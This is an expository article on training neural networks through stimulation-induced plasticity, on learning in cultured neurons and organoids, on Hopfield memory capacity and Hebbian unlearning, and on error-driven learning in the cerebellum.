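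Next, the computer searches for a useful stimulation pattern, entirely in software. For any candidate pattern, it can predict the firing rates, the weight changes they would cause, and the resulting loss. It improves the pattern by gradient descent on the stimulation values, and restarts from a random pattern if it gets stuck. Finally, the computer applies the chosen pattern to the network. Borra and colleagues put the duration of this step at roughly 30 seconds in a living culture. The weights never change exactly as predicted, but the computer can use the next round of probes to correct its estimate.

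The computer does all the credit assignment. To find out how a weight affects the rate of an output neuron k, it calculates

∂r_k/∂w_ij = [(I − D w)⁻¹]_ki D_ii r_j

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the steepness of each neuron's response. The inverse matrix adds up every route by which a change at neuron i can reach neuron k, so it depends on all the weights in the network. The optimizer knows the gradient and the network does not. Borra and colleagues accordingly present the method as bioengineering and say that it has no direct relevance to how animals learn.

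### Feasible directions and falling loss

A very small weight change lowers the loss if its direction is within 90 degrees of steepest descent, as half of all directions in weight space are. Plasticity allows a much narrower set of directions, which Borra and colleagues draw as a cone with its tip at the current weights. If part of the cone lies in the half that lowers the loss, some stimulation will lower it, and the best stimulation produces the change with the largest component along steepest descent. Training stops when no part of the cone lies in that half, however high the loss still is.

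The four-neuron AND circuit gives a numerical example of this. Neurons 1 and 2 carry the two inputs, neuron 3 fires constantly at 1 and inhibits, and neuron 4 should fire at 1 when both inputs are on and otherwise stay silent. If the excitatory weights w_41 and w_42 are both 0.5 and the inhibitory weight w_43 is −0.3, neuron 4 fires at 0.7 when both inputs are on, which is too low, and at 0.2 when only one is on, which is too high. Steepest descent raises both excitatory weights and lowers w_43, all by the same amount.

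Under a Hebbian rule with the same positive η for all three synapses, the factor r_4 − θ gives all three weight changes the same sign. The best single step silences neuron 3 and raises only the excitatory weights, which gives an alignment of 0.82. A later step can strengthen the inhibition by holding neuron 4 below its threshold while neuron 3 fires alone. In the simulation of this circuit, the alignment was below 1 but stayed positive throughout. The network learned the task, though more slowly than with ordinary gradient descent.

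Overlap is not quite enough, because a step that starts downhill may overshoot if it is too long. Most machine-learning programs take smaller steps as they approach a minimum, but a stimulation period can vary only within the limits set by biology and equipment. Good steps also became harder to find during training. In the first of the larger tasks, the fastest rate at which the optimizer could reduce the loss fell from cycle to cycle.

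### Four digits and many solutions

The first task used 100 neurons: 15 inputs, 15 outputs and 70 in between, of which 50 were excitatory and 20 inhibitory. The outputs formed a small grid of pixels. Four input patterns had to produce the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, with high activity in some pixels and low activity in the others. No synapse ran directly from an input to an output neuron, so the intermediate neurons had to carry the signal.

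Borra and colleagues chose the patterns so that no linear network could do the task. A linear network's response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input. The input for 2 is the sum of the inputs for 0 and 1, so a linear network that produces the 0 and 1 correctly would respond to it with a 0 laid over a 1, which does not look like a 2.

Each excitatory neuron had a 20% chance of forming a synapse onto any given neuron, and each inhibitory neuron had a 50% chance. With 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, the network had about 2,600 synapses, 1,600 from excitatory neurons and 1,000 from inhibitory ones. The computer controlled 100 stimulation values, or one for every 26 synapses.

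Training took about 1,500 cycles. At first, the firing rates of all output neurons fell to the same low level because a second term in the loss penalised strong connections. This term also kept the network stable enough to settle quickly. The rates for bright and dark pixels then diverged until the digits were legible. Inhibitory neurons contributed most to separating the response to 2 from the responses to 0 and 1. The network stayed roughly additive where the task allowed it, and mixtures of the inputs for 0 and 3 produced approximately the corresponding mixtures of outputs.

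The loss for this task measures the network's behavior, and many different weight matrices produce the same behavior, which helps explain why training succeeds with so few controls. In the AND circuit, the simplest case, weights of 1, 1 and −1 work, but so do 2, 2 and −3. Any two excitatory weights of at least 1 will work if w_43 = 1 − w_41 − w_42, so the solutions fill a two-dimensional region of a three-dimensional weight space.

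The digit task is even more permissive. It constrains 4 × 15 = 60 pixel values through inequalities, requiring every bright pixel to exceed every dark one by a fixed gap. A network that satisfies these inequalities with some margin will still satisfy them after any small change to its 2,600 weights.

The simulations fit this explanation. Activity among the intermediate neurons stayed strongly correlated with their activity before training, and repeated runs ended in different states. The optimizer was finding a solution near each starting point, which required only moderate changes to the weights.

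Larger networks also learned the task faster and with less variable results. Borra and colleagues changed the number of intermediate neurons and kept 15 inputs and 15 outputs. If the connection probabilities stay the same, doubling the total number of neurons doubles the number of synapses per control, from 26 to 52. But the task still consists of the same 60 pixels, and the extra neurons provide more ways to produce them. More synapses therefore need not make training harder, but these results don't establish how difficulty depends on size, because the trend was not perfectly regular and Borra and colleagues had tuned the method's settings for 100 neurons.

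### A prescribed weight matrix

The second task removed this freedom by specifying every weight. The target was a ring attractor, a network that represents an angle by the position of a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. The bump stays in place without input, and a weak local input can attract it. Other researchers have observed such a network in the fly brain. In the model, 80 excitatory neurons form an outer ring and excite their neighbours, while 20 inhibitory neurons form an inner ring and suppress activity on the side opposite the bump.

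All pairs of neurons were connected, so 100 stimulation values had to guide about 10,000 weights. The loss was the squared distance from the target matrix, balanced so that the four combinations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons counted equally. In runs from ten random starting networks, the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly to a very low value. After about 700 cycles, which would take six hours at 30 seconds each, the weight matrix closely resembled the target and a local input could pin the bump at any angle.

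The optimizer's early stimulation patterns were broad waves around the ring, which established the coarse layout of the connections. Later patterns contained progressively shorter waves, which filled in the detail.

The ring is a favourable target, which helps explain the result even though Hebbian steps cannot reach much of weight space. The 6,400 weights between excitatory neurons depend only on the distance between the neurons, so w_ij equals w_ji, and a product of firing rates has the same symmetry. The random starting weights included unequal pairs, but the homeostatic terms and the floor at zero can remove these differences. A one-way loop round the excitatory ring would have been a stricter test, because the Hebbian term alone cannot build one.

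A low structural loss also did not reliably indicate that the network worked. When Borra and colleagues reversed the sign of η for inhibitory synapses, the loss still fell. Two of the twelve parameter settings they tried ended with nearly the same loss and similar-looking weights, but only one of these networks responded selectively to angles. The plasticity rule had arranged the remaining errors in stripes across the weight matrix, and such organised errors can disrupt a bump even when they are small. A functional loss avoids this problem because a low value means that the network produces the required output.

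### What the method depends on

The optimizer needs strong stimulation. The paper's supplement gives a range of ±0.2 r_max for the digits and ±0.4 r_max for the ring. The main text gives "a few tens" of r_max, apparently a slip for "tenths". Borra and colleagues tried five limits from 0.1 to 0.3 r_max on the digit task, and training failed at 0.1.

The parameters may explain this. A neuron that receives stimulation of 0.1 r_max and little other input fires at about 0.09 r_max, because the response curve flattens slightly. This rate is just above the threshold for its excitatory synapses, 0.08, but below the threshold for its inhibitory ones, 0.12. In this task an inhibitory synapse strengthens only when the rate is above its threshold, and the initial connections are too weak to raise the rate that far. The computer could therefore weaken inhibition early in training but not strengthen it,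 and the task depends on inhibition. With stimulation of 0.2 r_max, the neuron fires at 0.17 r_max, which is above both thresholds.

The method tolerates a somewhat inaccurate plasticity rule. Borra and colleagues gave the computer and the network different values for the thresholds, learning rates and homeostatic constants. Errors of up to 10% affected the digit task less than the ordinary variation between runs. However, the computer's equation still had the right form in this test, whereas a real synapse might depend on spike timing or on chemicals that the equation leaves out.

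The trained weights are generally not a fixed point of the plasticity rule, so the network gradually loses what it has learned if plasticity continues after training. To preserve what was learned, an experimenter would have to repeat the stimulation, reduce plasticity, or include stability in the loss so that the optimization favors weights that the plasticity rule preserves.

The simulations also assume a separate stimulation value for every neuron, whereas current methods more often reach groups of neighbouring cells. In their slides for a talk, *Supervised task learning via stimulation-induced plasticity in rate-based neural networks*, Borra, Cocco and Monasson (2024) note that the algorithm works the same way with groups. They leave open whether control is always possible. They also list three difficulties, all of which experiments on living neurons face at once: strong noise, very large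 networks and the need for good knowledge of the system.

### Cultures that learn to stop a stimulus

Neurons grown in a dish form synapses and become spontaneously active. An array of electrodes in the dish lets researchers stimulate some places and record from others. In 2001 Shahaf and Marom trained such cultures of rat cortical neurons with a simple procedure, which *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2016) describes in detail. The experimenters stimulated one part of the network until a chosen group of output neurons increased its firing within a 50-millisecond window, then stopped and later started again. Over many repetitions, the response came sooner and more reliably.

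All the cultures learned this task. Only half succeeded at a harder version, in which one output group had to increase its firing while a second group did not.

Sinapayen and colleagues explain the learning by spike timing. No computer calculated a gradient, and the procedure did not specify which synapses to change. If the stimulus stops as soon as the output neuron fires, the last event at the synapse is an input spike followed by an output spike, which strengthens it. If the stimulus continued, more input spikes would follow the output spike and weaken the synapse again. When the output neuron's firing instead starts a stimulus, input spikes follow output spikes and the synapse weakens. The network therefore comes to produce more of the activity that ends stimulation and less of the activity that starts it.

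Shahaf and Marom instead proposed that stimulation keeps the network changing, so that it passes through one configuration after another, and that removing the stimulus freezes the current one. Sinapayen and colleagues object that a frozen solution should not need repeated training, and that the next round of stimulation ought to destroy it.

To test their account, they simulated networks of 100 spiking neurons with a timing-dependent plasticity rule at the excitatory synapses. Eighteen of 20 networks learned the selective task, taking about three minutes of simulated time on average, and none learned it without stimulation. But the networks met the criterion in an unintended way, because firing rates rose equally in both output groups and only the timing of their firing differed.

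Sinapayen and colleagues suspect that bursts, in which the whole network fires together, make selective learning difficult. This fits the Hebbian update rule, since a burst gives both output groups nearly the same activity and so changes their synapses in nearly the same way.

However, a changed response does not prove that a synapse changed. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2008 experiment in which the way spikes spread through a culture changed even though the experimenters had blocked synaptic transmission. It also cites work from 2010 in which stimulation that depended on the network's responses produced more lasting changes in connectivity than random stimulation did. Feedback therefore seems to help, but neither result shows that a culture can reach an arbitrary target.

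### Pong and the problem of controls

In 2022 Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The network's activity moved the paddle, and electrical stimulation conveyed the state of the game. Predictable stimulation served as a reward and unpredictable stimulation as a punishment. They based this on the free energy principle, the theory that neural systems reduce the mismatch between the inputs they predict and those they receive. A network that reduces this mismatch would learn to hit the ball, because hitting it brings more predictable stimulation. They reported that the cultures learned, and wrote in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience".

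A better score in a closed loop is weak evidence of learning, let alone sentience. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues) cites a later experiment in which an inanimate hydrogel, a water-rich gel, also improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. The gel has no synapses, so synaptic plasticity can't explain its improvement. Experiments on neurons therefore need controls that separate plasticity from other changes in the material and from the effects of the loop itself.

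In a closed loop, the computer that stimulates the network may also learn. *Autonomous Optimization of Targeted Stimulation of Neuronal Networks* used a reinforcement-learning program, which adjusts its actions by trial and reward, to learn when to stimulate 11 living networks to get a strong response. Performance improved in all 11, but the improvement came from the program's learning rather than the networks'.

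Robbins and colleagues used three comparison conditions to address this problem. They grew cortical organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of neural tissue, from mouse stem cells. The organoids had to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart. The pole's angle set the rate of stimulation for two recorded units (signals that probably come from single neurons), and two other units controlled the cart. The team used another five to twelve units for training.

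The team delivered training pulses only after the pole had fallen, and only if average performance over the last five attempts was worse than over the last twenty. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement-learning program chose pairs of training units whose stimulation had previously led to improvement. In the random condition, the team stimulated five units at random, and in the third condition it gave no training pulses.

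| Condition | 15-minute cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive training | 92 | 22.8% |
| Random training | 68 | 4.4% |
| No training | 131 | 2.3% |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint of 16 organoids. A cycle counted as proficient if it beat a threshold taken from the top 1% of the best random computer controller's results. The program did not intervene while the pole was in the air, so better balancing must have come from a change in the tissue's response. For the version published in *Cell Reports*, UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports success rates of 46% with consistent adaptive training and 4.5% with random training.

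The difference is large, but the choice of training units may not account for all of it, because adaptive training stimulated two units at a time and random training stimulated five. Many cycles also came from the same organoid, so treating them as independent overstates the statistical evidence. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in its first cycle, the team chose different input and output units. The success rates therefore describe circuits that had already shown some promise. The learning was also short-lived, according to a news report, *Lab-Grown Brain Cells Just Passed a Classic AI Test* (2026).

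### Sixty electrodes and 100,000 neurons

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, describes the largest search for effective stimulation so far. The researchers tested 1,296 combinations of frequency, current, pulse width and timing on 26 cultures of human neurons, over about 4,000 hours. The cultures steered a simulated agent towards food on a 6 × 6 grid. A sensor gave one of three readings for where the smell of food was strongest: ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. Activity in three regions of the culture determined whether the agent moved forward, turned left or turned right. The culture received regular bursts of stimulation after useful moves and irregular stimulation after other moves, a scheme adapted from the Pong experiment.

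In the final stage, five cultures each played a single episode of 150 moves, and five others each played five episodes of 30 moves with two-minute rests. For the cultures that played five episodes, Zhou and colleagues measured how often the chosen move agreed with the sensor, which would happen 33% of the time by chance:

| Group | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
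| Best 10% of settings | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Worst 1% of settings | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Best 1%, regions reassigned to other moves | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Fluid without neurons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The same equipment without cells shows almost no trend (last row), which is direct evidence against the hydrogel objection. The rise in the best group is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues selected this group by its score in these same trials, which inflates its overall agreement. This selection does not readily explain the upward trend, because choosing by total score should favour all five episodes about equally. But nearly all the gain came in the last episode, and the top 10% of settings improved by only seven percentage points.

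The controls also lack living cultures that received feedback unrelated to their moves, so the improvement could be a general effect of repeated stimulation rather than learning from feedback. Most of the improvement was in moving forward at the right time. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the left and right regions in the recordings, agreement in the best group still rose from 0.33 to 0.41.

They also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network, a standard artificial system that learns from reward. With the same number of moves, the best cultures earned 1.18 times as much reward as the artificial networks in one long episode and 1.25 times as much over five short ones. The artificial networks needed at least four times as many episodes to match them. This comparison tests learning from few trials on a very simple task. It does not show how either system assigned credit to its connections.

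The experiment tested stimulation as a form of control under conditions far from those that Borra and colleagues simulated. The experimenters seeded each dish with 100,000 or 200,000 neurons on 60 electrodes, or about 1,700 or 3,300 neurons per electrode. If each neuron formed only ten synapses, a dish would contain at least a million synapses, or about 17,000 per electrode. The simulations had 26 synapses per control in the digit task and 100 in the ring.

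In practice the experimenters had even less control, because all the electrodes in the input region delivered the same frequency at the same time. Feedback was either regular or irregular, and no program chose which neurons to stimulate by estimating the weights. The cultures' own plasticity had to turn this coarse feedback into changes at individual synapses. Zhou and colleagues recorded spikes rather than synaptic weights, so their data cannot show how closely those changes followed a gradient.

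## Hebbian and error-correcting storage in memory networks

A Hebbian rule and an error-correcting rule can use the same synapses and presynaptic activity, and differ only in the postsynaptic factor. The Hopfield network, a model of associative memory that John Hopfield introduced in 1982, shows how much this factor matters. The network stores patterns of activity and, when it starts from a damaged version of one, settles into the complete pattern. Physicists have calculated how many patterns it can store with Hebbian weights and with the best possible weights.

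### Storage and recall

Each of the N neurons has a state s_i, which is +1 when the neuron is active and −1 when it is silent. The neurons update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its total input:

s_i → sign(Σ_j w_ij s_j)

A pattern ξ^μ assigns +1 or −1 to every neuron. During storage, an outside input holds the neurons in each of P patterns in turn, and the synapses add up one Hebbian product per pattern:

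w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with w_ii = 0

Suppose four neurons store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the network then starts from (−1, +1, −1, −1). Neuron 1 receives ¼ from each of the other three neurons. The total, ¾, is positive, so neuron 1 switches to +1, which restores the stored pattern.

Hebbian weights are symmetric, so the network has an energy, E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, that no update to a neuron's state can raise. Montanari and colleagues describe recall as a descent through this landscape to a nearby minimum. Unlike gradient descent on a loss, this descent changes the neurons' states and not the weights. Besides the minima that correspond to stored patterns, the landscape contains spurious minima that match none of them.

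### How stored patterns interfere

To test whether a pattern is stable, put the network in pattern 1 and multiply each neuron's total input by the state it should have. A positive result means that the neuron stays as it is. With the Hebbian weights, the result is approximately

1 + (1/N) Σ_{μ≠1} Σ_{j≠i} ξ_i^1 ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_j^1

The 1 is the signal from pattern 1 itself, and the double sum is interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random and unbiased, each of its roughly PN terms is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The sum then has a variance of about PN, and dividing by N reduces this to P/N. The noise is nearly Gaussian, and a neuron flips when the noise falls below −1. For 1,000 neurons:

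| Patterns stored | Standard deviation of the noise | Neurons wrong after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.08%, or about 1 |
| 138 | 0.37 | 0.36%, or about 4 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 8%, or about 79 |

These errors then alter the input to every other neuron. If the errors were unrelated to the stored patterns, the network could store up to about 0.64N patterns and still keep some resemblance to pattern 1. But a neuron flips because of interference from other patterns, so each flip brings the network closer to those patterns and strengthens the interference. *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes this as an avalanche, in which one unstable neuron can ruin the recall.

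Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky included this feedback in a calculation of 1985, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, give more general equations that reduce to the 1985 result. For a network without random noise in its updates, they combine into one condition:

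√(2P/N) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π) e^(−x²)

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 for positive x, and erf(x) is the overlap between the recalled state and the stored pattern. An overlap of 1 means perfect recall. The right-hand side peaks at 0.525 near x = 1.51, so recall is possible only up to P/N = 0.525²/2, or 0.138. At that limit the overlap is 0.967, so 1.6% of the neurons are wrong. With 100 patterns in 1,000 neurons, the errors settle at about 0.1%, barely more than after the first step. With 500 patterns the equation has no solution, and the network loses the old patterns as well as the new ones.

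The capacity is much lower if recall has to be perfect. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) gives Hopfield's estimate as N/(2 ln N), which is 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. *Efficient Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2012) gives N/(4 ln N), or 36 patterns. The second formula is stricter because it requires every neuron to be right in every pattern, while the first allows a few of the patterns to contain an error. The method behind the 0.138N figure is also not fully rigorous. Mathematicians have proved lower bounds under a stricter definition of recall, first 0.056N, then 0.071N and later 0.08N.

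### Better weights for the same synapses

In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the network could store with the best possible weights. To store P patterns, every neuron i must satisfy ξ_i^μ = sign(Σ_j w_ij ξ_j^μ) for every pattern μ. Each neuron's condition involves only its own incoming weights, so the problem splits into N separate problems, one per neuron. As *Neural networks* (2023) explains, Gardner calculated the volume of weight settings that satisfy one neuron's condition for all P patterns. This volume shrinks as P grows, and for random unbiased patterns it vanishes at P = 2N.

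An older counting argument by Thomas Cover gives the same number. A neuron with N inputs can produce exactly half of all possible assignments of +1 and −1 to 2N patterns, if the patterns have no special alignment. With two inputs and four patterns, for example, it can produce 8 of the 16 assignments. In a large network, the fraction of assignments it can produce drops abruptly from almost all to almost none as the number of patterns passes 2N.

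The best weights therefore store about 14 times as many patterns as the Hebbian weights, using the same number of synapses (N² − N, or roughly N², because no neuron connects to itself). Storing 2N patterns amounts to about two neuron states per synapse, compared with 0.138 for the Hebbian weights.

Part of the difference comes from the symmetry of Hebbian weights. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, give the theoretical limit for symmetric weights as N patterns, so symmetry accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of seven arises because the Hebbian rule adds every pattern at full strength, regardless of how the patterns overlap. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes a rule that removes these overlaps and reaches N, but it has to invert the matrix of correlations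 between patterns, which a synapse cannot do with local quantities.

The perceptron rule can approach 2N without a matrix inversion. Each neuron compares its target with the output that the other neurons would produce, and changes its weights only if the two differ:

Δw_ij = η (ξ_i − s_i) ξ_j

When the neuron is wrong, ξ_i − s_i equals 2ξ_i, and the step is a Hebbian one, 2η ξ_i ξ_j. When it is right, the step is zero. For patterns of +1 and −1, the perceptron rule is therefore Hebbian learning that stops at each neuron as soon as that neuron is correct. One neuron can stop while its partner continues, so the two weights between them need not stay equal. (Without symmetric weights the network may have no energy function, and it may not always settle.)

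A natural loss for one pattern is the total amount by which the neurons' inputs fall on the wrong side of zero. The perceptron step exactly follows steepest descent on this loss. A Hebbian step makes the same weight changes at the neurons that are wrong but also changes the weights of all the others. Its alignment with steepest descent is the square root of the fraction of neurons that are wrong. When 8% are wrong the alignment is 0.28, and when 0.08% are wrong it is 0.03. As errors become rare, nearly all of the Hebbian change goes to neurons that need no correction, where it adds interference to the other patterns.

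The perceptron rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but it takes many passes through the patterns, whereas Hebbian storage takes only one. The perceptron rule is also local here, because the outside input that imposes the pattern gives each neuron its own target, ξ_i.

Storing a pattern also doesn't guarantee that the network can recover it from a damaged version. Benedetti, Ventura and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised perceptron learning vs unsupervised Hebbian unlearning*, found that patterns stored with no margin were stable only if the network started exactly on them. Training until every input clears zero by some margin lets the network recall patterns from a wider range of starting points, but it can then store fewer of them. The limit of 2N applies to patterns with no margin.

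### Inferring the error from the total input

The perceptron rule is difficult to apply in practice because, while the outside input holds a neuron in its target state, the neuron's output equals its target, and comparing the two reveals no error. To detect an error, the neuron would have to compare its target with the output it would have had without that input.

Alemi, Baldassi and colleagues (2015), in *A three-threshold learning rule approaches the maximal capacity of recurrent neural networks*, found a way to recover this information from the neuron's total input. The model's neurons each have a state of 0 or 1 and excite one another through plastic synapses, while a shared inhibitory signal keeps overall activity stable. A pattern arrives as a strong input to the neurons that should be active, and the inhibition it triggers reduces the input to all neurons.

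With 1,001 neurons, half of them active in each pattern, and an outside input of 190, the net effect is +95 for neurons that should be active and −95 for the rest. Let θ be the threshold above which a neuron fires, and put two more thresholds at θ − 95 and θ + 95. If the other neurons' input would leave a neuron 10 above or below θ, there are four cases:

| Target | Input without the pattern | Input with the pattern | Change to synapses from active neurons |
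|---|---|---|---|
| Active | θ + 10 (correct) | θ + 105 | None |
| Active | θ − 10 (wrong) | θ + 85 | Strengthen |
| Silent | θ + 10 (wrong) | θ − 85 | Weaken |
| Silent | θ − 10 (correct) | θ − 105 | None |

The total input alone determines how synapses from active neurons change. They strengthen if the input lies between θ and the upper threshold, weaken if it lies between the lower threshold and θ, and otherwise stay the same. This reproduces the perceptron rule without a separate error signal. Moving the lower and upper thresholds further apart adds a safety margin.

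In simulations, the 1,001 neurons stored 1.6N patterns with no margin, at least eleven times as many as a Hopfield network of the same size. Alemi and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 2N to the finite network, the step size and a cap on the number of presentations. When they required recall from damaged patterns, the advantage over the Hopfield network shrank but stayed above a factor of two. With only a fifth of the neurons active in each pattern, the network reached at least 70% of the theoretical maximum at every margin they tested. Capacity barely changed when patterns within a category resembled one another, up to a correlation of 0.75 with the category's prototype.

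The rule works well only if the strong input stays above about 2.4√N, or 76 for this network. Below that, the inputs to the two groups of neurons overlap too much, so some synapses strengthen when they should weaken, and capacity drops sharply. The outer thresholds must also match the input's strength, and Alemi and colleagues assume that a slow process adjusts them. Their rule predicts that plasticity stops when a neuron's total input is very high. Experiments support the lower three regions (no change, weakening, then strengthening), but Alemi and colleagues knew of only one study in which plasticity declined at high rates.

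### Hebbian unlearning

In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a way to improve Hebbian storage without presenting the patterns again. After storage, the network starts from a random state and settles into some stable state s*. Every synapse then undergoes a small Hebbian change with its sign reversed:

Δw_ij = −(ε/N) s_i* s_j*

The network repeats this many times. Researchers often call each repetition a dream, because Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison suggested in the same year that dream sleep removes unwanted associations. Random starts often lead to spurious states, so unlearning weakens these more than the stored patterns.

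Benedetti and colleagues measured a capacity of 0.589N with every pattern perfectly stable. Marinari and colleagues estimated roughly 0.86N, allowing 2% of the neurons to be wrong. Both figures are well above 0.138N, although every step is still a symmetric product of two activities. But the amount of unlearning matters. According to the formulas Benedetti and colleagues fitted, a network of 800 neurons with 240 patterns and ε = 0.01 stores all of them perfectly after about 12,000 dreams and begins to lose them after about 27,000.

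At the earlier of these two points, the network recovered damaged patterns as well as one trained by the best symmetric version of the perceptron rule, and the two networks had similar weights. The first weight updates pointed in a poor direction, but about halfway through, the updates were well aligned with the line from the Hebbian weights to the perceptron solution. The spurious states carry information about the interference that produced them, and this information partly replaces an explicit error signal.

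*Eigenvector dreaming* (Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues, 2023) explains this through the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. Where stored patterns overlap, their contributions add up and produce large eigenvalues. Unlearning lowers the largest eigenvalues until they are nearly equal, while most eigenvectors barely change. A simplified procedure that directly subtracts the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue reached 0.55N.

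In 2026, Marinari and colleagues tested how far unlearning depends on idealised conditions. They capped the size of each weight, because real synapses cannot grow without limit. With a cap, new patterns gradually replace old ones, so Hebbian learning no longer fails all at once, but a large network retains only about 0.043N patterns. Unlearning raised this to 0.139N. It also worked over a wide range of settings, whereas alternating storage and unlearning without a cap required the two to balance almost exactly. Marinari and colleagues argue that evolution could find such a broad optimum more easily.

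Takeuchi and colleagues analysed a variant that subtracts the average correlation between neurons during very noisy activity, instead of waiting for the network to settle. They estimate a capacity of 0.27N for one choice of settings and a maximum of about 0.4N within a narrow range of settings. A synapse could measure the correlation between its own two neurons, but the approximation they analysed calculates it by inverting a matrix. Benedetti and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had clearly demonstrated synaptic changes of this kind in the brain.

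Unlearning itself needs no targets, but the Hebbian storage before it imposes a state on every neuron. Baldi and Sadowski object that the Hopfield model oversimplifies learning because all its neurons are visible and have targets. The gap between 0.138N and 2N is therefore the capacity lost by ignoring errors that each neuron could in principle detect for itself. It does not explain how a neuron in a real circuit would receive its target, or how a hidden neuron could learn without one.

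## Brain circuits that give each neuron its own teaching signal

Outside a Hopfield network, a neuron needs some other source for its target. The delta rule shows how little that source has to provide. For a single layer of linear neurons, with inputs r_j and outputs r_i, two lines are enough:

L = ½ Σ_i (T_i − r_i)², where r_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j

−∂L/∂w_ij = (T_i − r_i) r_j

The second line follows because w_ij affects only neuron i. Its right-hand side is the delta rule's weight change, apart from the learning rate, so the delta rule follows steepest descent exactly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and ten outputs has 10,000 weights but needs only ten teaching signals.

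A biological signal may be cruder than T_i − r_i, and the cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that the errors in a large layer are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. For one training example, the alignment is then:

| What each neuron receives | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Its own error | 1 |
| Only the sign of its error | 0.80 |
| An all-or-none signal for errors in one direction, otherwise nothing | 0.56 |
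| The average error of a group of 7 neurons | 0.38 |
| The average error of a group of 15 neurons | 0.26 |
| Only the size of its error, without the sign | 0 |

Learning works nearly as well when the teaching signal loses the size of the error, but fails when it loses the sign. If k neurons share a signal, the alignment falls to 1/√k when their errors are unrelated and is unchanged when their errors are the same.

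### Purkinje cells and climbing fibres

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to coordinate movement. Purkinje cells are the only output neurons of its cortex, and they inhibit neurons in the cerebellar nuclei. Mossy fibres carry signals about the body and its surroundings and excite granule cells, which make up about half of all neurons in the brain. The axons of the granule cells, called parallel fibres, pass through the flat dendritic trees of the Purkinje cells and form synapses there. Each Purkinje cell receives about 150,000 of these inputs, according to *From the perceptron to the cerebellum* (Brunel, Hakim and Nadal, 2025). *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) gives about a million for humans.

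Each Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre, or occasionally two, from a small structure called the inferior olive. The fibre winds around the cell's dendrites and makes synapses almost everywhere on them. When it fires, the Purkinje cell produces a complex spike, a burst with a distinctive shape that floods the dendrites with calcium. Parallel fibres drive simple spikes, which the cell produces 50 to 70 times a second even at rest. A signal from the olive can therefore reach the synapses without being lost among the simple spikes.

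Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, proposed that each olive cell fires when the cerebrum commands one elemental movement. During rehearsal, the climbing fibre activates its Purkinje cell while the parallel fibres carry information about the context. If the synapses from active parallel fibres strengthen at that moment, the context alone can later trigger the movement. In the notation used here, the rule is Δw_ij = η T_i r_j, where T_i is 1 when the climbing fibre fires and 0 otherwise. This is Hebb's product with a target in place of the neuron's own activity. Like Hebbian storage in a Hopfield network, the rule has no term for the current output, so the synapses keep strengthening after the cell has learned its response.

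Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, independently developed a similar theory in which learning weakens synapses, arguing that storing information by strengthening them would be unstable. A complex spike briefly stops the Purkinje cell's simple spikes, and Albus proposed that the cell learns to pause in the same context without the climbing fibre. If parallel fibres make the cell fire towards the end of the pause, that firing counts as an error, and each active synapse weakens in proportion to how strongly it is driving the cell. Once the cell has learned to pause, there is no error and the weights stop changing.

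Albus compared this with the perceptron rule, but the match is not exact. A synapse's effect on the cell depends on its weight as well as its input, so its weight changes by roughly −η r_i w_ij r_j. This is the delta rule for a target of zero, multiplied by the current weight. The weights are positive, so every change has the right sign and a small step reduces the error, but strong synapses weaken more than they would under steepest descent.

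In both theories, only one layer learns, and a single layer cannot learn every task. Albus gave the example of a cell with two inputs that should respond when either is active alone but not when both are. No set of weights achieves this. If five granule cells recode the inputs so that each combination activates different granule cells, the task becomes easy. Marr calculated that if two mossy-fibre patterns share 80% of their active fibres and each granule cell responds to a particular set of three, the overlap between the granule-cell patterns falls to 51%. The granule cells are hidden neurons, but in these theories they need no error signal because their input synapses do not have to learn. Early recordings showed dense, low-dimensional granule-cell activity, which would make recoding less useful. More recent experiments have shown the sparse, high-dimensional activity that the theories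 require.

### Evidence for error-driven learning in the cerebellum

Masao Ito's group reported in 1982 that parallel-fibre synapses weaken when their activity coincides with climbing-fibre input, as Albus had predicted. Active synapses can also strengthen when the climbing fibre is silent. A simple model combines the two effects:

Δw_ij = η (c₀ − c_i) r_j

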